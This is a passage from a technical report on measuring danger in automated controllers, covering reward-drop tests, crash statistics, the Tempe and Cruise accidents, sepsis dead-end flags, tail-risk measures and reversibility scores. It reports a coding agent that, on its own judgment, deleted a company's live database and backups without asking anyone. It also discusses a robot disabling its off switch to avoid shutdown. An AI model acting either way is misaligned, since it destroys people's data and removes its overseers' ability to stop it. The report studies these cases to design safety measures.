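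Excessive caution can have other causes. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding a car for every second of forward motion taught it to avoid collisions but made it too cautious, because it had no reason to drive fast. Reducing the collision penalty would have been the wrong fix for this.

Large penalties also make returns hard to estimate. If the penalty for a crash is 10 million points and a crash happens once in 10 million crossings, crashes lower the average return by 1 point. But the standard deviation of the return is about 3,200 points, so estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about a billion crossings. A program that learns from far fewer crossings may change its behavior sharply after one crash and then gradually revert.

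### What a single reward cannot express

Some requirements cannot be expressed by any penalty. The rewards discussed so far are *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Knox and colleagues note that designers cannot always convert a score for a whole run into a Markov reward, citing work by Abel and colleagues on the problem. Two small examples show why.

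The first case involves a limit on risk. A delivery company can send its trucks by a fast road, which earns 10 per trip and causes two crashes per 1,000 trips, or by a slow road, which earns 6 and causes none. If the company allows one crash per 1,000 trips, its best plan is to send half the trucks each way, which earns an average of 8 per trip. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each crash can't make this plan the only best one. The fast road scores higher if the penalty is below 2,000, and the slow road scores higher if it is above 2,000. At exactly 2,000, every mixture scores the same, including sending all the trucks by the fast road, which exceeds the limit.

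In the second example, a warehouse robot passes two blind corners on each run. It may keep left at both or right at both, but it must not switch, because people step out on the side they expect to be clear. Suppose that the state at the second corner does not record what the robot did at the first. If left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total, M, then the totals for left-right and right-left must add up to 2M, since they contain the same four rewards. Neither can exceed M, so both forbidden routes also earn M.

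Designers can fix this by recording the robot's first choice in the state and penalizing a switch. Without that record, the expected reward drop from a random change of side at the second corner is zero, even if someone is about to step into the robot's path.

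## Records from roads, hospitals and accidents

Accident records count injuries, deaths and lost data directly, so nobody has to infer the harm from a reward function. Their weakness is that severe events are rare. The driverless-taxi company Cruise (2024) published an investigation into an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One event over that distance is compatible with a true rate between one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million.

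### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so safety engineers try to use them to estimate how often crashes happen. *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts* (Tarko, 2018) starts from the driver's delay in responding. In a traffic conflict, two road users come close to colliding and at least one responds in time. The analyst asks how much more delay would have led to a collision.

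When drivers are at first unaware of a hazard, Tarko argues, their delays follow a *Lomax distribution*, in which most delays are short but a few are very long. The probability that a delay exceeds x is

P(delay > x) = (1 + x/s)⁻ᵏ

where s sets the scale and k determines how quickly long delays become rare.

For example, suppose an observer counts every encounter in which a driver comes within one second of being too late to avoid a crash. If s is one second and k is 6, a driver who has reached that point has an 8.8% chance of waiting at least another half second and a 1.6% chance of waiting the full second and crashing. After 100 of these encounters, the observer would expect about 1.6 crashes, even if none had occurred. The estimate is rough because 100 encounters determine k only to within about 1, which puts the expected number of crashes between 0.8 and 3.1.

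Like a safety margin, the spare time in a conflict measures how long a controller can go wrong before damage occurs. But the safety margin is based on random actions, while Tarko's delay is based on a driver who carries on as before, as inattentive drivers do.

Inattention and random actions can have different effects in an autonomous car. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck 50 meters away and can brake at 7 meters per second squared. It needs 28.6 meters to stop, so it must start braking within about 1.1 seconds. If it makes ten decisions a second and holds its speed for 12 of them before braking, it hits the truck at 6 meters per second. If it takes 12 random actions instead, it brakes part of the time and may stop before reaching the truck. An analyst could test for inattention by repeating the controller's previous action instead of drawing random ones.

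Tarko's paper is a theoretical and numerical study, so it does not show how well such estimates match recorded crashes. One difficulty is that crashes increase more slowly with traffic than conflicts do. In simulations reported in *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (2023), the number of conflicts between two crossing streams of traffic was proportional to the product of their flows. For recorded crashes, each flow in that product is raised to a power below 1.

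If both flows double, the simulated conflicts quadruple. If crashes in the data rise with the square root of each flow, they only double, so each conflict is half as likely to end in a crash. The paper suggests that heavier traffic may slow vehicles down and give drivers more time to react. An analyst who applies the rate of crashes per conflict from a quiet crossing to a busy one would therefore overestimate crashes at the busy one.

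FHWA, the US highway agency, compared simulated conflicts at 83 intersections in British Columbia with crash records. A mismatch could mean that the simulated drivers behave unrealistically or that conflicts are only weakly linked to crashes.

### Minor accidents and severe ones

In 1931, the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones in the same proportion only if both have the same causes, but managers have often taken his ratio to mean that it will.

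The record of Uber's test cars is a counterexample. It appears in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport-safety board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. In the 18 months before that death, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves:

- Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 cases and sideswiped it in eight.
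- The test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane.
- A human operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.
- Passers-by vandalized a stopped test car in two cases.

In Tempe, by contrast, the car failed to predict the path of a woman crossing the road. Uber could have prevented all 25 rear-end crashes without fixing that fault. Preventing them might even have made the fault more dangerous, since an obvious way to avoid being hit from behind is to brake less abruptly. However, this is one small fleet, and by the 3/N rule, finding no similar failure in 37 incidents is still consistent with up to 8% of incidents having that cause.

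More recent data also contain many crashes that other drivers caused or helped cause. NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, analyzed 272 angle and sideswipe crashes in which another vehicle struck a car whose automated system was engaged. In one, a passenger getting out at the curb opened a rear door into a passing SUV.

Calculating a crash rate from the count requires the distance driven, and the count does not measure how often automated cars fail to notice people. Severe crashes take much longer to accumulate. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a fatality applies only to deaths.

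Minor crashes are also a poor test of an alarm based on the expected reward drop. If a car is waiting at a red light and another driver is about to hit it from behind, a few random actions will usually change little, so the drop will be small. Tuning the alarm to catch these crashes might make it worse at detecting the car's own errors.

### Dead ends in hospital records

Hospitals keep detailed records of both treatments and deaths, so an analyst can study the approach to a catastrophe without simulating it. Fatemi and colleagues, who looked for medical dead ends, used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The method had four steps:

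1. Divide each patient's stay into periods of four hours, with 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments per period. The treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure.
2. Train a neural network to summarize the patient's history as a state.
3. Train a second network to estimate the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment, and a third to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery.
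4. Take the median estimate across the 25 treatments, and raise a red flag if the probability of death is at least 25% or, in the third network, if the probability of recovery is at most 75%.

The researchers used the median because the best of the network's 25 estimates is likely to be badly wrong. They also defined a yellow flag with looser thresholds of 15% and 85%.

They tested the method on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, none of whom they had used for training.

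| Result | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| In an apparent dead end up to 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Treatment flagged as harmful 24 hours before the end | over 12% | 0.6% |
| Red flag for more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Survivors outnumbered the dead by more than nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If every patient had a record 48 hours before the end, the first row corresponds to about eight correct warnings and five false ones. Long-lasting flags were more reliable. About 92 of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with about 13 survivors.

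Only 5% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours, and 13.9% had one throughout their last eight. A doctor who relied on the flags alone would have had no early warning of most deaths.

A red flag also does not prove that a patient was in a dead end, since it requires only an estimated 25% chance of death, whereas death is certain in a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag. Of these, 77 survived, so they could not have been in a dead end. The researchers conclude that doctors can still save many patients when the first flag appears.

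Fatemi and colleagues' evidence about treatment is harder to interpret. The estimates worsened sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors greatly increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The treatments the doctors chose scored well below the five best of the 25 options. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients toward a dead end.

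But doctors may have increased treatment because they noticed a deterioration that the 44 measurements did not capture. In that case, the illness caused both the treatment and the death. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and nonsurvivors had similar estimates and similar organ failure scores before this point. That makes an obvious difference between the groups less likely, but they may still have differed in ways that were not recorded. The researchers left the question of cause and effect to future work.

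In these records, "death" means the last entry for a patient who died, which may come hours or days before the death itself, for example when the patient asked to stop treatment. Some flags may therefore predict a decision to end care. The 2021 study did not test the method at a second hospital, and doctors did not review the treatments the method advised against. The study shows that the flags are associated with death, but it does not show that acting on them would save lives.

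An analyst could calculate an expected reward drop from the same estimates by comparing the doctor's choice with the average of all 25 treatments. The result would be unreliable, because a uniform average gives rare treatments as much weight as common ones, and the records contain few outcomes for the rare ones. For example, doctors rarely give the maximum dose of a blood-pressure drug to a patient whose blood pressure is normal.

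### A test car in Tempe, 2018

For individual accidents, an analyst can instead ask whether a random-action test would have raised an alarm shortly before the harm. The accounts of the three accidents discussed here describe no such test, so the answers are this report's own reasoning. They assume that a simulator can reproduce the accident and, for the cars, that the controller makes ten decisions a second.

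In the first accident, Uber was testing its automated system in a Volvo SUV at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, then to bicycle |
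| 1.5 | The system predicts that she is partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it erased the history of her movement, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or traveling along the next lane. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

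Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. It relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, but it detected the emergency almost a second too late.

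The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

A random-action test four seconds before impact would probably have raised no alarm. The objection about mistaken policies applies here because the controller's own actions led to the woman's death. Some bursts of random actions would have slowed the car enough for her to get across. If 30% did so and her death carried a penalty of 1,000, the drop in reward would be −300 without discounting, which is a gain, and the safety margin would be unlimited. Delay does not explain the lack of an alarm, because a penalty 40 steps away keeps 67% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99.

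A proxy based on Q-values might have done better. At 2.5 seconds, the system treated the woman as a cyclist in the next lane, and a learned controller might have given a very low value to swerving toward her. The gap between its Q-values would then have been large. But the gap would also be large whenever the car passed a cyclist, so the operator would have heard many alarms on an ordinary trip.

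According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its updated software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The undisturbed run is safe with that version, but a burst of random actions that delayed braking by three seconds could have been fatal. The safer car would therefore have had a small safety margin in the same scene, while the car that killed her would have had an unlimited one.

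The repeated changes in classification were a more direct warning. An alarm set to sound at the third change would have gone off about 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Whether the alarm was usable would depend on how often the classification changed three times on harmless trips. Uber could have measured that from its records, as its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

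### A pullover in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The times below come from the engineering firm Exponent's analysis, which is part of the investigation that Cruise published.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
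| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car pulled over because of two errors. Its collision detector misclassified the impact as the woman hitting the side of the car, which called for a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error led it to look for another stopping place.

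Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, cites a calculation in Exponent's analysis indicating that the car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 meters) away. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 0.7 g needs 4.9 meters to stop, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. A computer might react in that time, but a human driver almost certainly could not.

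The second movement is less controversial. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

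If an analyst ran the random-action test during the 0.05 seconds when the car was stationary, the planned maneuver would be about to do the harm, so random actions could easily do less. A random mix of braking and acceleration would move the car less smoothly and perhaps less far. The reward lost to random actions would then be negative if the reward penalized the dragging.

The drop in reward could also be close to zero, because the policy takes over again after the burst. It would still misclassify the collision and rely on an incorrect map, so it would pull over a few seconds late and still drag the woman. The random actions would prevent the harm only if they changed what the controller does afterward, for instance by triggering the fault detection that eventually stopped the real car.

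A badly designed reward could even produce a positive drop for the wrong reason. If the penalty for a collision applies only once, at first contact, the dragging adds nothing to it. If the reward also favors clearing the lane, random actions lose reward by delaying the pullover. An alarm that summoned a human might still have helped if the car had waited for an answer. But an operator who relied on the drop to judge what mattered would have concluded that the car should finish the maneuver.

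Comparing the planned maneuver with standing still would have been more informative. Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking the lane and 1,000 for moving with a person under the car, and there is a 1% chance that someone is there. Moving then has an expected penalty of 10, ten times the penalty for waiting. The comparison works only if the controller assigns some probability to its account of the collision being wrong. If it sets the chance of a person under the car to zero, moving has the lower expected penalty.

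Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The company said the car might try to pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary, and NHTSA quotes this description of the defect in a document closing its investigation.

### A deleted database, 2026

The third accident involved a language-model agent. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The next day, Crane, the company's founder, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Most of the press coverage draws on his account.

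Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem without asking a human, and deleted a storage volume that held live customer data at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

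An AI coding agent wiped a startup's database with a single command, and the whole sequence reportedly took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports Crane's criticism that Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The agent's access token also had broad permissions, which let it reach the live environment from staging.

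An early report, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, said that the deletion wiped out months of customer data and caused a 30-hour outage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the data was eventually recovered.

Whether a random-action test would have given a warning depends on how often the agent would have made the same choice. As with the agent that chose among 20 actions, random commands just after the credential mismatch would have lowered the reward if the agent deleted the volume less often than they would, and raised it if the agent did so more often.

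If the agent had resumed control after the random command and deleted the volume anyway, the drop would have been closer to zero. One accident does not show which case applies. PocketOS could find out by recreating the situation with dummy data and running the agent 100 times.

The analyst would also have to draw from a list of commands, because random text would almost never produce a valid request to Railway.

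The worst-case drop would have been large throughout the session, because one command could destroy the data and the backups as long as the agent could use the token. An alarm based on this drop would have stayed on the whole time, so it could not have identified the dangerous moment. It could have revealed the dangerous design before the agent started work. Restricting the token to the staging environment, storing backups elsewhere or requiring a human to confirm deletions would each have reduced the worst-case drop.

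An alarm that only notified a person would have come too late in any case, because nobody could have read it, understood the command and stopped it within nine seconds. The software would have had to hold the command until someone approved it.

A short burst of random commands would not resemble the sustained, purposeful action that caused harm in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own agents. A mistaken deletion is closer to a random command because it takes only one step.

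## Arguments about what else should count

In Tempe, the controller's own actions led to a death, and at PocketOS a single command wiped a database and its backups. The expected reward drop is an average over random actions, so it is a poor gauge of the danger from a controller's own actions or from a single destructive command. Other measures would capture much of what it leaves out, but each has drawbacks.

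### Severity, exposure and controllability

Safety engineers grade harm without a reward function. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, defines catastrophic harm by death and irreversible loss, so a death is catastrophic no matter how little reward the controller loses. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard separately for severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often the vehicle gets into the situation) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm).

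The expected reward drop merges severity with something like controllability, because it multiplies the size of a loss by the chance that random actions lead to it and the controller fails to recover. It omits exposure, because it describes a single moment without accounting for how rare that moment is. The table shows two invented situations with the same drop.

| Situation | Loss in reward | Chance of the loss after a random burst | Drop | Occurrences in 1,000 trips |
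|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a railway crossing | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 |
| Parking next to a post | 20 | 50% | 10 | 1,000 |

An operator who sees only that reward dropped by 10 can't tell a small chance of a fatal collision from an even chance of a scraped bumper.

An analyst can record the most severe grade of harm in each disturbed run and report the probability of each grade. This needs no new kind of simulation, although someone has to define the grades and the simulator has to detect them. To measure exposure, the analyst counts how often moments like the disturbed ones occur on ordinary trips.

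Exposure is irrelevant to a live alarm, since the vehicle is already in the situation, but a developer needs it to decide which hazard to fix first. Controllability in the ISO sense also depends on people. The expected reward drop is the same whether the driver is alert or the seat is empty, because the simulation always returns control to the policy.

### The worst outcomes

An average can hide how bad the worst outcomes are. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximizing long-term reward does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses. The usual remedy is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

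The table applies it to the two states that have ten actions and the same mean drop of 9.

| Outcomes included | Nine actions lose 10 each | One action loses 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Worst 20% | 10 | 45 |
| Worst 50% | 10 | 18 |
| All | 9 | 9 |

The safety margin already uses a 95th percentile, but a percentile ignores the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose that, at one proxy level, 96% of moments have a drop of 1 and the other 4% have a drop of 1,000. The 95th percentile is 1, so a tolerance of 1 permits the disturbance, even though the average drop in the worst 5% of moments is about 800.

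*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a similar example. One controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. The second controller is safer when judged by the 70th percentile, because 1.99 is less than 2. Banks once assessed market risk with such percentiles, but in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to use conditional value at risk.

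To decide which measures of risk are reasonable, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover whatever the robot may cost. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. They start from the axiom that all costs are in money, and add six more:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
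- Multiplying every cost by a constant multiplies the deposit by the same constant.
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If two robots' costs rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

Adding the variance to the average loss, a common way to allow for risk, violates the first of the six. Suppose that in four equally likely situations one controller loses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another loses 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never does worse, but its average plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second. Variance alone also ranks the first as riskier, which counts against the criticality measures that use it.

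The six axioms allow different weights on the tail, since the plain average, the worst case and conditional value at risk all satisfy them. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any measure satisfying the axioms is a weighted mixture of conditional values at risk for different shares of outcomes. If an operator gives half the weight to the average and half to the worst 10%, the two states in the table score 9.5 and 49.5. The operator still has to choose the weights, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

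Giving all the weight to the worst case can make a controller useless. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. García and Fernández give an example in favor of weighing the worst case, in which one policy's average return is 1 point higher than another's but its worst possible return is 266 points lower. Most operators would gladly accept the lower average. But they also describe a learning method based on the worst case that proved extremely pessimistic when a researcher tested it in a simulated world with a cliff.

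Tails also take many runs to estimate. Grushin and colleagues required at least ten disturbed runs for each moment and burst length, and the worst tenth of ten runs is a single run. To get ten runs in the worst 1%, an analyst needs 1,000 runs. If ten runs were enough to estimate the average, running 1,000 would extend their week of computing to about two years.

Estimating a percentile across moments more accurately also requires more data, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of moments. By the formula Grushin and colleagues use, reducing the possible error at one proxy level from 9 percentage points to 1 takes about 1,500 moments at that level instead of about 40.

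A tail measure can even give inconsistent results from one step to the next. Suppose an operator accepts an average loss of up to 10 in the worst half of outcomes, and a truck is equally likely to take either of two roads. The first road always leads to a loss of 10. The second leads to a loss of 20 a quarter of the time and no loss otherwise, so its worst half also averages 10, and both roads are acceptable. Before the junction, the worst half of all outcomes averages 12.5, so an alarm would sound there and then stop once the truck was on either road.

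Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding such contradictions by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backward from the end of the task, though they admit that the result is harder to interpret. A plain average is easier to interpret and also avoids the contradictions. If the average loss is 10 on each of two roads, it is also 10 when calculated before the junction.

### The level of danger

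Focusing more on the worst outcomes does not help in a dead end, where even the worst 1% of disturbed runs lose no additional reward. An operator also needs to know how likely a failure is.

Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, proposed a *Hazard Indicator* for each state, which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each failure state within a set number of steps. Their *Risk Indicator* multiplies each probability by the severity of that failure before adding them up. If a robot has a 10% chance of scraping a wall, with a severity of 1, and a 1% chance of hitting a person, with a severity of 1,000, the Hazard Indicator is 0.11 and the Risk Indicator is 10.1.

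They tested both on a grid of 60 squares, where a robot made at most three moves. In three of the four test cases, the robot was equally likely to move in any direction. Under those rules, a robot next to a single failure square and away from the edges has a 33% chance of reaching it. From two squares away in a straight line, the chance is 6%, and from four or more moves away it is zero.

Fiorino and colleagues found that using a very large number of steps could make the indicator less effective, and they recommend values suited to operation close to a failure. On a small grid, a robot that moves at random for long enough will reach the failure square from anywhere, so every square would score close to 1. But a short limit misses failures that take longer to happen. With a limit of three steps, the indicator is zero for a controller that is falling and will hit the ground in four steps.

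For a trained controller, the analyst should use the policy's own actions instead of random ones. A truck that drives well along a cliff road is in little danger, although three random turns of the wheel might destroy it. To estimate the probability of failure, the analyst can restore the saved state, run the undisturbed controller many times and count the failures. Four seconds before the collision in Tempe, this estimate would have been close to 100% in a simulator that reproduced the accident, while the expected reward drop could have been negative.

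The best reply is that the level of danger does not show where a different action would help. An operator who always attends to the controller most likely to fail may spend the whole shift on ones that nobody can save. The probability of failure is more useful alongside the drop in reward from random actions. When both are high, the next few actions could make things much worse. If failure is likely but the drop is small, random actions change little, though a person may have options that a random burst rarely tries, such as sustained hard braking or warning the people below.

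### Whether anyone can undo the damage

Military safety standards treat irreversible loss as catastrophic, and an analyst can measure irreversibility without assigning a reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how easily a robot can still get from its current state to other states. The aim was for robots to avoid unnecessary damage without designers having to list every kind.

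In their simplest version, reachability is the highest probability with which any policy could ever get from one state to another. A natural penalty is 1 minus the reachability of some baseline state, such as the one the robot started in. But this reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase has nothing to lose by breaking 99 more. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over all states:

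penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(current, y), 0)

where R(x, y) is the reachability of y from x.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and the robot can at first bring about all eight combinations. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, and the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 after the second vase and 0.875 after the third, so it grows with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with 100 vases, the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them.

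The choice of baseline causes other problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test world, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks may then put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and simulate what follows to include delayed damage.

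Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the reachability of states with the ability to pursue other goals. A robot that spills paint on a factory floor makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever its designers really wanted. For an action a in state s, their penalty is

|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, nothing)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, nothing)| + …

where each Q belongs to a different auxiliary reward function. They divide this by a measure of scale, multiply it by a weight and subtract the result from the task's reward. The auxiliary functions were random, and five were enough to prevent damage in a small grid world.

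The penalty also counts gains in ability, because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The basic version failed the off-switch test because it compares an action with doing nothing for a single step, after which the robot could still disable the switch. In an example with the discount factor used in the experiments, disabling the switch early incurs a penalty of 1, compared with 250 if the calculation included the shutdown the robot avoided. Simulating several steps ahead fixes this but requires a model of the world.

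Both groups designed penalties for training. To find dangerous moments, an analyst could instead measure how much reachability a random burst destroys compared with the policy's own actions. When the controller is one step from the ledge, this measure would register a fall because the controller could not climb back up, even if the designers had scored the fall at 5. If the policy itself does the damage, as in the Cruise car's pullover, the analyst should compare the policy's actions with doing nothing, though doing nothing is a poor baseline for a truck at full speed.

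The strongest objection is that irreversibility is not the same as harm. Some serious harms, such as a broken leg, are reversible. Krakovna and colleagues note that making an omelette requires the irreversible step of breaking eggs. They answer that the penalty should have a low enough weight that the reward for making the omelette exceeds it. This brings back the problem of quantifying harm, since someone has to decide how much reward justifies a given loss of options.

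For language-model agents, researchers have taken the simpler approach of classifying actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world. It calls an action irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. It also defines a reversibility ratio for a task, which depends on the available tools. Developers can calculate this ratio before the task begins.

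*POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1 by searching for a way to undo them. A call keeps its full weight if it has an exact inverse, and loses a fraction if another call can only partly reverse it. For example, if the full weight is 1, a booking that the agent can cancel at a 20% loss scores 0.8. A call scores 0 if it irreversibly uses something up or has a side effect outside the system. Some calls keep their weight only if a stated condition holds at the time.

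Such a condition would have mattered at PocketOS. A catalog might have listed deletion as reversible because the company kept backups, but the backups were on the deleted volume. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses a registry, not a language model, to classify actions, but acknowledges that creating and reviewing the entries still takes judgment.

Several agent platforms already ask for human approval before consequential actions. Users who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them carefully, so it makes sense to base the requests on reversibility as well as risk. For example, an agent can draft an email without approval but should wait for approval before sending it.

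### Decisions that allow no second try

People can correct many bad decisions after the fact if each does little damage. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions." He uses the idea to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a system robust. On this account, a system can learn safely from its mistakes only where a few mistakes don't matter much.

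Suppose an overseer reviews a program's work after every 100 decisions and corrects any fault. If no 100 consecutive decisions can lose more than 5 units of reward, a fault can lose at most 5 before it is corrected, but the review comes too late if a single decision can destroy a company.

This condition requires the worst-case drop, since the average drop can be small even when one choice is ruinous. An analyst could define a stricter safety margin as the largest number of actions for which even the worst sequence loses no more than the tolerance. At a tolerance of 5, the stricter margin is 1 when the controller is two steps from the ledge, compared with an ordinary margin of 2. At three steps, the stricter margin is 2 and the ordinary margin is 6.

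The main objection is that almost nothing in the physical world is low-stakes. A driver on a two-lane road can hit an oncoming car at nearly any moment, so the stricter margin would be small for the whole trip. The margin, like the worst-case drop at PocketOS, is more useful before deployment than as an alarm during operation.

Low stakes also don't prevent harm from building up gradually. A program that wrongly rejects one insurance claim in 20 may do little damage in any 100 decisions but a great deal in a million. In Christiano's setting, people have time to notice and correct the fault, but they have to look for harm across many decisions instead of at critical moments.

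### Who bears the loss

All of these measures can still offset one person's loss with another's gain. In the example of the truck outside a school, random actions raised reward by 4 through earlier deliveries and lowered it by 5 through expected harm to pedestrians, so the drop was only 1. A pedestrian could reasonably object that the company and its customers save time by putting pedestrians at risk without asking them.

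Putting every cost in money does not answer this objection. Majumdar and Pavone's deposit would let the owner pay for the damage, but it is a single sum for all the victims, and no payment compensates someone who has died. Their last axiom also requires the same deposit for any two robots with the same distribution of costs. If one robot might swerve into a wall and injure its passenger, and another might swerve into a bystander with the same costs and probabilities, they count as equally risky even though the passenger chose to get in.

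An average over people also doesn't show how unevenly they share a risk. A fleet of trucks that causes one expected death a year might expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, or expose one person who lives beside the depot to nearly all of the risk. Only the person beside the depot has grounds to demand that the trucks stop, even though the expected harm is the same in both cases.

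To account for this, an analyst can keep a separate total for each group and apply the tolerance to each. Outside the school, the drop is −4 for the company and its customers and 5 for the pedestrians. A tolerance of 2 would permit the combined drop of 1 but not the pedestrians' drop of 5. A limit on the risk to any one person would also protect the neighbor, but it requires data on who is nearby and how often.

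The best reply is that banning all such offsetting would end deliveries, because every trip adds some risk for people on the pavement. Those people also receive parcels, so each may gain more from careful deliveries in general than they lose from a tiny added risk. This is a good defense of small risks that everyone shares, but it does not justify the risk to the neighbor, or any risk to people who never benefit from the deliveries.

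### The case for keeping the simple measure

Despite these objections, the expected reward drop has practical advantages that other measures often lack. An analyst can calculate it automatically in units the application already uses, so a logistics company that measures reward in dollars gets the drop in dollars. The drop is also a fixed standard for checking faster indicators, whereas a measured worst case depends on how well an adversary has searched.

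Reward is also a fair stand-in for harm in some tasks. García and Fernández observe that in a 2009 competition to control a helicopter, crashes carried large negative rewards, so the program with the highest total must also have kept crashes down. Where reward and harm differ, the analyst can keep the procedure and replace the reward with a harm score:

added harm = E[harm when the next n actions are random] − E[harm under the policy]

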